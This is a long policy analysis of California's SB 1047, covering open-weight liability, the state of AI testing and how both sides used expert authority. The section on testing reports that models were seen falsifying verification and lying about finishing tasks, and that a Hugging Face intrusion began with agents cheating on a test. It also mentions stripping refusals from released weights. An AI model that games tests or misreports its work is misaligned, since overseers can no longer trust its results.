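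Critics objected most to the duty to prepare for those changes. Nick Moran, another reader of Aaronson's blog, pointed out that the bill set no spending limit on modifications that combined a model with other software. Someone could produce a dangerous cyberweapon by connecting a harmless coding model to a program that tries thousands of small edits and keeps the best ones, even if the model only suggested harmless edits. Moran could not see how a developer could test for this, even in principle.

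Aaronson replied with a different example, in which a developer finds that its model can help start a pandemic, trains it to refuse such requests and publishes the weights. Someone else removes the refusals with a day of computing, and a third person uses the result to kill ten million people. Aaronson said that the developer had been reckless and that the law should discourage such a release. He was right about this case, but his developer knew of the danger and Moran's did not. A court should have excused Moran's developer, because the bill required reasonable care, not perfect foresight, but a developer giving its model away might not want to rely on a court to decide that.

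Research is another reason to publish weights. Ramakrishnan notes that interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, often requires direct access to the weights, which outside researchers can't get through a chatbot. Many of the academics used open-weight models themselves, and they acknowledged that such models can improve safety. They answered that some research may pose more risk than benefit. That is reasonable, but it does not show that a developer facing liability would withhold only the models whose risks outweigh their benefits. A developer could reduce the loss to research by giving trusted researchers the weights privately, but it would then choose who could examine its work.

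Private access would do little for competition, because smaller companies build products on open weights when they can't afford to train their own models. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, the law professor Mark Lemley said that large companies such as Google could set up compliance systems much more easily than startups. The bill's thresholds partly address this objection, since a startup using someone else's model would usually have had no duties under the bill. But they would not have helped a startup that lost access because the developer decided not to publish the weights.

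Foreign developers complicate the academics' case further. In an April 2026 interview that Ramakrishnan cites, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that Chinese open-source models would match the hacking abilities of his company's latest models within a year and a half. If he is right, an American developer that withholds a similar model would only delay the danger, and might deprive defenders of a useful tool. It is still unclear whether open-weight models help defenders more than attackers.

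### Should the user be responsible instead?

Some opponents wanted the law to hold people responsible for how they use AI, not for developing it. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called the bill an attack on open source in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. He argued that liability should apply only to products built for particular customers' needs. A proposal called *Making SB 1047 Illegal* started from the presumption that users are responsible for their own actions.

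This is often the right rule. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly modifies a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient gets a wrong diagnosis, the university should pay, unless the developer had reason to expect such carelessness. He also doubts that a developer should pay merely because someone learned to program from its model and later became a thief.

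The academics agreed that people who deploy AI dangerously should be responsible, but asked what the "application" is when a criminal uses a model to cause massive damage. No company has built a product in that case, and the criminal probably can't pay and doesn't care about being sued. The developer may be the only party that could have prevented the harm and would respond to the threat of liability. This is a convincing argument against exempting developers completely, but it doesn't settle how much developers should pay when several parties could have prevented the harm.

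AI agents strengthen the academics' position. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), a model's operators can do less to prevent harm as the model becomes more autonomous, or as the gap between their knowledge of it and the developer's grows. But agents also make it harder to tell who is responsible. Two law professors who signed the academics' letter, Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib, later worked on this problem with the philosopher Simon Goldstein. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), they ask how the law can tell one agent from another when deciding liability.

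*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes a proposed solution called the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could own property, and courts could seize the computing power its agents need. This would give victims someone to sue, but it would not solve the problem of the smaller developer, because an A-corp with $1 million could not compensate the victims of a $50 billion disaster.

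### Was the science of testing ready?

Some opponents thought the law should not require evaluations of AI models until scientists had learned how to do them properly. The academics disagreed, writing that developers were already testing their models and keeping risks at a reasonable level, and that this should not be optional. Their answer shows that companies could carry out tests, but not that the tests were reliable.

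Later evidence partly supports the opponents. The laboratory trial with beginners showed that a model's high test score can be a poor guide to practical danger, and the Hugging Face intrusion began with agents trying to cheat on a test. Ramakrishnan also quotes a May 2026 report by METR that AI companies had seen their models "falsifying verification" and lying about whether they had finished a task, so developers can't simply trust the results such models produce.

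Outsiders also struggle to check the companies' results. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the secrecy of AI development makes it "difficult or impossible" to know whether the safety measures companies report reduce the main risks. Ramakrishnan observes that independent testing groups depend on developers for access to their models and often employ the developers' former staff. Schwarcz and Wolff found little agreement about how to make AI safer beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.

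This is a serious problem for liability, because if experts can't agree on what a good test looks like, courts will be more likely to miss carelessness and to blame careful companies, so d falls and e rises. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that AI's complexity may stop victims from proving negligence at all, and considers strict liability a possible alternative. Ramakrishnan prefers a smaller change, under which a jury could infer negligence without further proof if a model behaves in a clearly unacceptable way, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide. This would help least with open-weight models misused by criminals, since a model that follows a criminal's instructions may not have malfunctioned.

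Immature science is a much weaker objection to the duties to test, publish and report. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that if the United States had required companies to report cyberattacks twenty years earlier, it would now know much more about which defences work. Putting off such duties until the science improves can therefore delay the evidence needed to improve it. Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, told the Lawfare podcast that publishing safety plans was a good idea and would have helped to clarify what reasonable care meant.

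Ramakrishnan himself has changed his mind about what the immature science of AI safety implies for regulation. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal for relying on tort law. He thought detailed regulation might be premature, because people understood little about AI safety and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In 2026 he wrote that understanding was still poor but dangerous capabilities were now emerging, and that independent parties needed legal power to check whether developers were investigating and reducing their risks properly. SB 1047 would have given auditors only part of that power, since they could not have ruled on whether a model was safe.

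## How did the campaign use the scientists' names?

Because the science of AI testing was unsettled, it mattered who vouched for SB 1047. Hinton and Bengio praised the bill when Wiener introduced it, six months before the August letter, and the campaign kept quoting them until Newsom's veto. Wiener's office helped arrange one of Bengio's contributions, and the Center for AI Safety took interview requests for three of the four professors. Both facts were public at the time, but a busy legislator could easily have missed them.

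### Expert warnings in the Senate's analysis

In its analysis of the bill for a hearing on 2 April 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee cited two open letters from 2023 to show its members that catastrophic risk deserved attention. One, from the Future of Life Institute and signed by Russell, called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The other, from the Center for AI Safety, was a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The committee wrote that "the most cited researchers of AI" had signed this statement, including Hinton and Bengio, the "godfathers" of modern AI.

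Ten pages later, the committee used Hinton's and Bengio's standing to answer Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that had complained that the bill dealt with "imagined threats" that had "no basis in reality". The committee replied that industry leaders and leading academics had publicly said the opposite. It repeated the line about extinction and quoted both men in support of the bill. Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth", and Bengio called SB 1047 a major step towards requirements he had already recommended to legislators.

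This fairly answered the charge that the danger was pure fantasy, because it showed that eminent researchers took the danger seriously. But Chamber of Progress had also complained that developers would have to guard against every conceivable harm, including harm caused by other people's use of their models, and Hinton and Bengio's reputations had no bearing on that complaint. The committee was more sympathetic to the critics on the drafting, calling some of the bill's language "arguably overly vague" and suggesting that Wiener define his terms more clearly.

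Both organisations behind the 2023 letters wanted SB 1047 to pass. The Future of Life Institute had written to the committee in support, and the Center for AI Safety was a co-sponsor of the bill. On page 15, the committee named the Center as the source of the extinction statement, and on page 32 it quoted the Center's account of organising it. But in the passages that relied on the scientists' authority, the committee did not mention that a sponsor of the bill had organised the statement.

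The two endorsements were also two months old. Senator Scott Wiener's office had published both, word for word, in its February announcement of the bill, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*.

Senator Scott Wiener had help from AI safety researchers on the legislation almost a year before the four professors wrote to Newsom. In September 2023 he unveiled SB 294, an outline of the later bill with no binding rules. His office quoted Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, and acknowledged that it had consulted his centre while developing the proposal.

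### "The top two most cited AI researchers of all time"

The campaign used superlatives for the scientists from the start. In the February announcement, Senator Scott Wiener's office called Bengio and Hinton "the two most highly cited machine learning researchers in the world". The announcement also mentioned warnings from the "three most cited machine learning researchers of all time", without naming them. When the Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, his office similarly called Bengio and Hinton "the top two most cited AI researchers of all time".

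Wiener's office gave no source or citation counts for the ranking in any of these releases. The claim is plausible, since both men have published influential work on neural networks for decades. But the exact order depends on the database used and on who counts as an AI researcher. The August claim also covered more people than the February one, because machine learning is only one branch of AI.

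The nickname "Godfathers of AI" was more misleading than the ranking. The August releases called Hinton and Bengio "the 'Godfathers of AI'", as if there were only two, and left out LeCun, who opposed the bill. A legislator who read only the press release would have thought that the founders of the field agreed. TIME was more careful in its article on the August letter, which identified LeCun as both a third godfather and an opponent of the bill.

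In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, written to critics on 20 May, Wiener (2024) conceded that existing models could not cause the harms the bill covered. But he added that two federal agencies and "the godfather of AI himself" agreed that future models might soon pose such risks. He presumably meant Hinton, but did not name him.

The campaign used Hinton's February statement the most. Senator Scott Wiener's office repeated it on 29 August in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* and a month later in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. The campaign also put a version on its website's front page, *Urge Governor Newsom to sign SB1047 into law*.

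| Date (2024) | Where | Description | Hinton's February statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Wiener's announcement of the bill | "the two most highly cited machine learning researchers in the world" | In full |
| 2 April | Senate committee's analysis | Among "the most cited researchers of AI" | In full |
| 20 May | Wiener's open letter | "the godfather of AI himself" | Not used |
| 28 and 29 August | Wiener's releases on the final votes | "the top two most cited AI researchers of all time" | In full, twice |
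| Before the veto | Campaign's front page | "Godfather of AI" (Hinton only) | Shortened and reordered |
| 29 September | Wiener's response to the veto | Same as in August | In full |

The same statement by Hinton therefore appeared at least six times in eight months. He made it before legislators amended the bill, but Wiener's office did not date it in the later releases, so readers could have taken it for a comment on the final text. Hinton signed two more documents in favour of the bill in September, so the office did not misrepresent his opinion, but it kept using the old quotation when it had newer evidence of his support.

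The quotation also contrasted with the rest of the August releases. Wiener called SB 1047 "a light touch, commonsense measure", and a few lines later Hinton praised it while arguing for laws with real teeth. The two descriptions are compatible, since a law can have few requirements and strong penalties, but they would have appealed to different readers.

The campaign's front page merged separate sentences of Hinton's statement without marking the changes. Hinton had called the bill a sensible way "to balance those concerns" and said he was still passionate about AI's potential to save lives. The short version cut the quoted words and the remark about saving lives, and it put his demand for legislation with real teeth before his praise for the bill. It kept his remark about AI's "incredible promise", so the meaning barely changed, although Hinton sounded a little less torn. He may have approved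 the new wording.

Wiener's office was careless with dates too. In both August releases, it wrote that Bengio had published an article in Fortune "today". This was wrong both times, because Fortune had published the article on 15 August. The office probably copied the paragraph from an earlier release. It removed "today" from its response to the veto.

In February, on 29 August and after the veto, Wiener's office also cited a survey of a much larger group of AI researchers. In it, 70 percent wanted safety to have a higher priority, and 73 percent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. A survey can reach people who would never volunteer to endorse a bill, but the office did not name this one, and neither finding was about SB 1047.

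### Getting the message out

TIME had the exclusive on the August letter, and Bengio and Lessig also emailed it comments. A year earlier, TIME had broken the news of Wiener's SB 294 as an exclusive, and in September Axios had the exclusive on the employees' statement. Campaigners often offer exclusives because an outlet may give a story more attention if nobody else has it.

TIME told its readers about a possible conflict of interest only on the opposing side, reporting that Fei-Fei Li's startup had received money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was campaigning against the bill. It did not mention the bill's sponsors, or that one of them had organised the extinction statement that Hinton and Bengio signed in 2023.

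Eight days after the letter, Fortune published Bengio's article, a reply to Li's criticism of the bill. Fortune disclosed at the bottom that Wiener's office had facilitated the article, which could mean that the office introduced Bengio to an editor or helped with the text. In its press releases, Wiener's office listed the article as support for the bill without mentioning its own part in the publication.

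The timing also suggests that Bengio may have known about Wiener's concessions in advance. Bengio wrote that he hoped "additional key amendments" would meet some of industry's concerns, and Wiener announced the concessions the same day. But Wiener had been promising changes in public for months, so anyone following the bill could have expected more amendments.

The campaign's website hosted the August letter, the academics' letter, the letter from Saunders and Kokotajlo, and Wiener's open letter from May. On the day of the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action offered journalists interviews with Bengio, Lessig and Russell, and directed requests to an address at the Center for AI Safety. The list also included three former OpenAI employees and the actors Mark Ruffalo and Sean Astin, but not Hinton.

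Other supporters also relied on the scientists' authority. In a letter to Newsom reported by the Los Angeles Times (2024), J.J. Abrams and other artists wrote that the bill's billionaire opponents dismissed the danger as fantastical but that "leading engineers, academics and policymakers" disagreed. The artists neither had nor claimed expertise in AI, so their letter added no evidence that the warnings were right, though it was evidence of how widely they had spread.

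### Who drafted the letters?

TIME wrote that the four professors had co-authored the August letter. Neither that letter nor the academics' letter names a drafter, and TIME did not report who wrote the first version. The wording offers some clues:

| Point | Wiener, February and May | August letter | Bengio in Fortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the bill | "light touch" | "remarkably light-touch" | "light touch" |
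| Official approval | No "licensing or permission" | No licence or permission | Not mentioned |
| Liability without fault | Rejected "automatic liability" | No strict liability | Not mentioned |
| Why California should act | "an indispensable role to play" | "an indispensable role to play" | "makes state action indispensable" |
| Standard of regulation | Not mentioned | "bare minimum for effective regulation" | "bare minimum for effective regulation" |
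| California's past leadership | Not mentioned | "green energy and consumer privacy" | "green energy and consumer privacy" |

Bengio had signed the August letter a week before the article and could reuse its phrases, which would explain the similarities between the two. Bengio and colleagues also defended the bill with the same points Wiener had made in May, and used a distinctive phrase that also appears in his February announcement. Someone who worked on the letter had probably read the campaign's material or helped to write it.

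But this is weak evidence that the campaign wrote the letter. Critics had said the bill would create a licensing regime, so any defender would have denied it. The Assembly committee had also used the phrase "the bare minimum" in June. And the passage on *Chevron* deference, a doctrine under which courts had often accepted federal agencies' readings of the law, is something Lessig might have added himself.

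The professors portrayed AI as much more dangerous than Wiener did. In May, Wiener thought the next generation of models "probably won't" have the hazardous capabilities the bill addressed, and accepted that frontier models might never have them. The professors wrote in August that the next generation posed severe risks if companies developed it carelessly. If Wiener's office had drafted the letter on its own, it would have had little reason to contradict him. The more alarming claims probably came from the professors, or from people at the Center who shared their concerns.

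The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* has less in common with Wiener's material. Its long passages on liability and open-weight models answer objections that researchers were likely to raise. It also says that "some of us" had pointed out how regulation made other complex technologies safer. This probably refers to the August letter, which made the same point about aircraft and medicines, so whoever drafted the academics' letter in September seems to have had the earlier one at hand.

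The campaign openly helped members of the public write to Newsom. In *How to help pass crucial AI safety legislation with ten minutes of effort*, it offered a template and advised people to keep their letters short and simple. It also suggested that they draft letters for relatives and friends to forward to him. Anyone who wanted to organise a letter-writing event could contact the Center for AI Safety.

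The organisers evidently saw nothing wrong with one person writing a letter and another sending it under their own name. They may have helped the professors in the same way, but their advice to the public doesn't show that they did. Help with drafting wouldn't make a letter dishonest, since busy people often sign texts that somebody else has prepared and are still responsible for the contents.

### Ties between signatories and sponsors

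The best-documented tie to the sponsors is the extinction statement, a Center for AI Safety project that Hinton and Bengio signed before the Center co-sponsored SB 1047. In 2024 the Center also helped journalists reach Bengio, Lessig and Russell. These ties show cooperation, but not that the sponsors paid any of the four.

Critics focused more on who funded the bill's sponsors. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported that the Center for AI Safety received funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with close ties to effective altruism (EA). This movement tries to use evidence to do the most good and takes a strong interest in the risk of human extinction from AI. Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, responded to a list of the bill's supporters who had ties to the movement by writing, "EA just doing EA things."

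Tan's remark implied that the support came from a single network. There are some grounds for this, since the organisations backing the bill in April included the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and several student groups working on AI safety. A shared philosophy or funder gives some reason to doubt that every organisation reached its view separately, but it does not show that a scientist's judgement is insincere.

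The bill's supporters described their aims as practical. Wiener told Goldman that SB 1047 was "a light touch, basic safety bill", and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said his organisation tried to focus on "super-reasonable issues". Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, did not respond to Goldman, but he had told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content".

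Hendrycks, who headed one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, also advised Musk's company xAI, which the bill might have regulated. Opponents often warned that regulation would protect a few large AI companies from competition, and his work with xAI could seem to support that concern. But the bill would have been an odd way to help xAI, because it would have given the company the same duties as its competitors.

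Mark Nitzberg, the executive director of Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, also signed the academics' letter. The signatories said they were acting in a personal capacity and were listing their affiliations only to identify themselves, so neither the centre nor the University of California had endorsed the bill.

It is unclear whether any of the signatories helped write SB 1047. In February, Bengio said that the bill moved towards requirements he had recommended to legislators, but he did not say which legislators. In Fortune, he wrote that "leading AI and legal experts" had helped develop it. If he was one of them, he was partly endorsing his own advice, which would make him better informed about the bill but less independent of it.

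Senator Scott Wiener made more of the experts' involvement after the veto, when he answered Newsom's complaint that the bill lacked empirical analysis. His office quoted him as saying that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill, and that it was "patently absurd" to suggest it lacked a basis in evidence. Wiener did not name the experts or point to any evidence they had used.

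### Ordinary advocacy or hidden coordination?

There is a strong case that this was ordinary advocacy. The campaign did not have to persuade the scientists that AI was dangerous, since Hinton, Bengio and Russell had all publicly warned about it in 2023. The August letter expressed more alarm than the bill's author had in May. The sponsors were public and put their contact details on their press releases. Their opponents organised too. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, set up a website urging people to write to the legislature against the bill, according to TIME.

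The opposite reading is that the campaign presented the scientists as independent judges while helping them behind the scenes. The best evidence for this is Fortune's disclosure, which Wiener's office did not repeat when it promoted the article. The reuse of Hinton's statement without its date also supports this reading. But neither shows that any scientist said something they did not believe, and the public record does not show that the campaign wrote the letters.

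The evidence fits organised advocacy better than deception, although Wiener's office should have disclosed its role in Bengio's article whenever it cited the article. The repetition may have misled people more than the coordination did. A legislator who read the February announcement, the April analysis, the August letter, the Fortune article and the release on the Assembly vote would have seen Bengio's support five times, but it was still one scientist's opinion, and the later documents contained little about how he had reached it.

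Senator Scott Wiener again relied on experts when he put forward a new AI safety bill, SB 53, in 2025. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from his office, credited the recommendations of "some of the world's leading AI experts". Newsom himself had brought these experts together, so he could hardly dismiss their work as the product of Wiener's campaign.

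## How did opponents answer the appeal to expert authority?

Opponents of SB 1047 answered the scientists by citing eminent experts of their own, questioning the supporters' judgement, attacking the evidence and asking who stood to gain. Supporters replied in much the same ways. The most useful exchanges were about immature safety tests, open-weight models and whether the law should regulate a technology or its uses. Much of the rest was about the people who had signed the letters rather than their arguments.

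### Rival experts

Fei-Fei Li became the opponents' counterpart to Hinton. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, Li (2024) argued that SB 1047 would hurt developers, open-source software and university research. Fortune published the article on 6 August, a day before the four professors' August letter, so Li was not replying to it, although Hinton and Bengio had backed the bill since February. Before the article's text, the magazine called her the "Godmother of AI" in the headline, the author's note and the photo caption.

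Another opponent, the business lobby the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), repeated the nickname the next day in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. On 9 August, CalChamber (2024) announced that "tech experts" and a leading Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, opposed the bill.

Members of Congress relied on Li too. On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives, including Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill and called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", as Fortune (2024) reported. In *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely noted that Pelosi and the eight members prominently cited Li's article. Pelosi wrote that people viewed Li as "California's top AI academic and researcher". Wiener's office made the same kind of claim about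 Hinton and Bengio, calling them the most cited AI researchers of all time.

Yann LeCun's credentials were closer to the signatories', because he had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Anyone who thought the prize qualified them to advise Newsom had to say the same of LeCun. The bill's sponsors avoided this difficulty by not mentioning him. Gandhi replied to Pelosi and the House members on behalf of Encode Justice in *Setting the Record Straight*. He told them to listen "first and foremost" to "the experts who laid the very foundation for the field", and named only Bengio and Hinton.

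By mid-September LeCun had also signed *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, listing his post at New York University but not his job at Meta. The letter lists 228 signatories, but at least four people appear twice. Three Berkeley professors head the list. Going by the titles they gave, only nine signatories were professors, compared with 29 on the academics' letter. Most of the others were founders, executives, investors and engineers, including three people from Andreessen Horowitz or its cryptocurrency business.

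The veto letter is only a few sentences long. The signatories predicted that the bill would stifle open-source development and small businesses, and asked for regulation "grounded in evidence". They did not discuss whether AI might cause a catastrophe. One signatory added a comment urging Newsom to respect "brilliant AI thinkers" who opposed the bill, making the same appeal to authority as the bill's supporters.

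Lofgren and her fellow House member Anna Eshoo (2024) appealed to a different kind of expertise in a letter to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas on 19 August. They cited fifteen hearings since 2019 in which AI risks had been a major focus, and a committee staff of "scientists, engineers, and legal and policy experts". These advisers had studied legislation as well as AI, so their expertise was more relevant to the bill than that of a famous computer scientist with no experience of drafting laws. But Lofgren and Eshoo were sometimes as vague as the scientists. They wrote that the linguist Emily Bender had contradicted many of the bill's assumptions at a hearing in October 2023, but didn't say which ones.

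### Bengio's reply to Li

CalChamber and Pelosi presented Li as a rival authority, but she never said whether future AI models might help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, which was the main scientific question. She objected to the burdens the bill would impose and to the harms it didn't address. A legislator could therefore accept everything Hinton and Bengio believed about catastrophic risk and still agree with her.

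Bengio answered Li in Fortune on 15 August. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, also replied, in *Dear Fei-Fei*. The table compares their answers with the July version of the bill, which was current when Li wrote.

| Li's objection | Bengio's answer | Marcus's answer | What the July text supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can't foresee every use but would be liable for misuse | Makers of other dangerous products accept safety rules | The bill concerned only a few very serious harms | No duty to foresee every use, but possible liability for other people's misuse |
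| A "kill switch" would devastate open source | The duty applied only to models under the developer's control | The same | Bengio and Marcus were right |
| University research would suffer | None | Most duties applied only to training runs above $100 million | No university model was large enough, but researchers might have had fewer open-weight models to study |
| The $100 million threshold was arbitrary | It spared startups and smaller companies | Companies that can spend this much are not "little tech" | Any fixed threshold is partly arbitrary |
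| The bill ignored bias and deepfakes | None | None | Li was right |

Li's clearest mistake was about the kill switch. Legislators had already limited the shutdown duty to copies that a model's original developer controlled, but she feared that other developers would stop building on open-source models if someone could delete those models at any time.

She overstated the bill's direct threat to universities. She wrote that it would "deal a death knell to academic AI", but conceded a few sentences later that academic models fell below the threshold. The bill would have covered universities directly only if they had received enough money to train much larger models. The indirect danger was more serious, because if companies had stopped publishing the weights of their best models, students and researchers would have lost access to them.

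Bengio did not really deny this. He wrote that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open-source models much more advanced than existing ones. He wanted developers to think harder before publishing such models, and some would presumably have decided not to publish. Li counted that as damage, while Bengio thought it was partly the purpose of the law. Expertise in computer science could not settle this disagreement, because it depends on how much risk the public should accept in return for open research.

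Bengio also contradicted himself slightly. He praised the bill for relying on developers' own assessments of risk, then wrote in the next paragraph that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework". He could have resolved the contradiction by mentioning the yearly independent audits, but he left them out, as the four professors had in the August letter.

Marcus unfairly criticized Li for not addressing the four professors' remark that sandwich shops faced more regulation than dangerous AI systems. They published it the day after her article. Otherwise his reply was useful. He assumed that Li was writing in good faith, compared her claims with the bill and asked what she would do about mass-casualty risks instead. She had said that she supported AI legislation and offered to work with Wiener on it, but her article did not propose a way to prevent those harms.

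### Who had a "distorted view" of AI?

LeCun made the best-known attack on the supporters' judgement on 11 September, two days after the employees' statement. He wrote that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would be able to do in the near term. VentureBeat described his comment as a direct response to Hinton's endorsement of the statement, and the disagreement as a battle between "AI titans".

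LeCun was almost certainly talking about the company employees. He blamed the distortion on their "inexperience", their naivety about how difficult the next steps in AI would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". The charges of inexperience and of overestimating an employer's lead don't apply to Hinton, who had worked on neural networks for decades and had left Google the year before.

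LeCun's criticism was incomplete even as applied to the employees. Saunders, Kokotajlo and Leike had left OpenAI and were criticising the company, and Chris Olah, who had co-founded Anthropic, was an experienced researcher. LeCun also gave reasons why people might be wrong without showing that they were. Employees may well exaggerate their company's progress, but they may also see new models before outsiders do.

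Later events supported the employees on the point that mattered most for the bill. They had warned that cyberattacks might soon become a severe risk, and two years later OpenAI and Anthropic were restricting access to models because of their hacking abilities. LeCun could still be right that the industry's current methods won't produce human-level intelligence, but a model does not need it to break into a computer network.

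A better objection to Hinton would have been that expertise in machine learning does not make someone an expert in law or economics. The bill's best-known opponents seem to have made little of this, perhaps because it applied equally to them. LeCun, a computer scientist, made forecasts about the economy. In June he asked whether SB 1047 would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". According to *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), he also predicted that startups would "just die" without open-source AI. Kokotajlo, who was also not an economist, predicted that the "stifling of AI progress" would not happen.

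Supporters could cite some people with relevant training. Lessig had signed the August letter, and five law professors signed the academics' letter. Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies regional economies, especially Silicon Valley. She did not expect the region's technology companies to disappear because of "reasonable regulation that carries a small burden of compliance". Her opinion on this question deserved more weight than Hinton's or LeCun's, but she assumed the burden would be small, which opponents disputed.

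### Andrew Ng's electric motor

Andrew Ng, who had founded the Google Brain research group, answered the scientists' argument more directly in an article for TIME after the Assembly vote. He argued that legislators should regulate what people do with AI rather than the underlying technology. He compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's maker can't guarantee that nobody will put it in a bomb, he argued, so it makes more sense to regulate the bomb.

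If Ng was right, the bill put its duties on the wrong people, however serious the risks were, and expert agreement about the danger would not have refuted his objection. The academics gave a better reply when they asked who would be responsible if a criminal used a model directly.

One weakness of Ng's comparison is that SB 1047 never asked for a guarantee. A group of Caltech researchers who opposed the bill made a similar mistake when they called the required level of confidence "virtually impossible". The standard at that time was "reasonable assurance", which, as Brookings pointed out, did not mean full certainty. Legislators had replaced it with "reasonable care" by the time Ng wrote.

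The comparison is also weak because a motor contributes very little to a bomb. The bomb maker could buy a similar motor almost anywhere, and it doesn't help with the design. SB 1047 already excluded such minor contributions. A model that found the weak points in a power grid and wrote the attack code would have contributed far more.

Governments also regulate some materials before anyone misuses them, such as explosives and dangerous pathogens. Whether a frontier model is more like a motor or an explosive depends on what it can do, which has to be tested. Ng assumed it was more like a motor when he dismissed the dangers as "hypothetical harms". The supporters chose convenient comparisons too. Bengio compared AI with medicines, aircraft and food, for which regulators have established safety tests, but nobody had equally reliable tests for AI models.

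### Lofgren and Wiener on the evidence

Lofgren gave the most careful version of the argument about evidence in a letter to Wiener on 7 August, the same day as the August letter. House Science Committee Democrats published the text. She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models, and cited a paper on the social effects of open models. She criticized the bill for concentrating on "hypothetical existential risks" rather than discrimination and misinformation, which she said were already harming Californians.

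Her other main objection was that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". Developers had no standard tests to confidently establish that a model could cause a critical harm, so she argued that it was too early to make them liable. On open-weight models, she cited the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which had advised the government in a July report not to restrict such models yet, but to watch for signs of danger.

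Wiener replied on 11 August that the bill dealt with new pathogens and with cyberattacks that could shut down the electric grid or the banking system, not with the "Terminator" kind of risk. He had the stronger argument here, because the bill's threshold of $500 million in damage is far below human extinction. Several of the bill's leading supporters had warned of extinction, which helps to explain the confusion, but the bill's text did not depend on the motive Lofgren was criticising.

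He also had a good answer to the complaint that SB 1047 left out discrimination and deepfakes. California's legislature usually considers such problems in separate bills, and he listed nine then before it. About 30 of the more than 50 AI bills from the start of the session were still under consideration. A bill on catastrophic risk did not prevent legislators from dealing with other harms, so the omission was a weak reason to reject it.

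Wiener was less convincing when Lofgren asked for scientific evidence, because he mostly gave her more expert opinion. He quoted a former national security adviser, an unnamed specialist who was impressed by how quickly AI models were improving, and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who expected models to be able to create new pathogens soon. He also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and a federal standards agency all took such dangers seriously. He did not mention the RAND or OpenAI experiments on biological attacks, neither of which had found a statistically significant benefit from AI.

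Gandhi went further than Wiener, claiming that AI systems had "already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons". The two experiments did not support a claim that strong. His statement that researchers had turned GPT-4 into a system with "rudimentary" hacking skills was better supported.

Lofgren said that SB 1047 required companies to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that did not yet exist. This was wrong in two respects. Wiener pointed out that NIST had published a detailed draft in July, and Gandhi added that the bill did not make the guidance compulsory. But the draft was not a set of proven tests, and Wiener accepted that the standards were still developing. He argued that a legislature that waited for complete clarity would never pass a law. That is a reasonable argument for starting early, but it does little to help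 a developer decide what a court will expect.

Wiener corrected Lofgren's description of the shutdown duty, which repeated Li's mistake. He also disputed her remark that the bill had moved quickly, since he had published an outline almost a year earlier and the bill had already passed five committees and the full Senate.

In their letter of 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged that Wiener had improved the bill and praised its public reporting requirements. They also made a stronger argument than before. They wrote that the federal government should stop people from using AI to build biological or chemical weapons by controlling the physical tools and materials that an attacker needs. If such controls worked, they would protect the public from attackers with or without AI, and from models that developers released outside California.

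Controlling dangerous materials was a real alternative to part of the bill, and the four professors had not discussed it. But it does not help against cyberattacks, which require only a computer. And a government can control these materials while still requiring developers to test their models.

After the veto, Lofgren repeated that rules on AI risk "should be based on empirical data", according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). She was right that there was little data in 2024. But the scientists' claim was about models that did not exist yet, so a lack of harm from earlier models could not refute it.

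### The study behind "no existential threat"

Eight organisations, including the trade group NetChoice, wrote to Newsom in August that the harms described in the bill were "entirely theoretical". They were right that nobody had yet caused mass casualties by misusing an AI model, but the same would be true of any new technology before it caused its first disaster.

They then cited the "latest independent academic research", which they said had concluded that language models "pose no existential threat to humanity". The quotation links to a ScienceDaily news item, and its wording matches the first sentence of a press release from the University of Bath (2024). Researchers from Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt carried out the study and published it in August in the proceedings of a leading computational linguistics conference.

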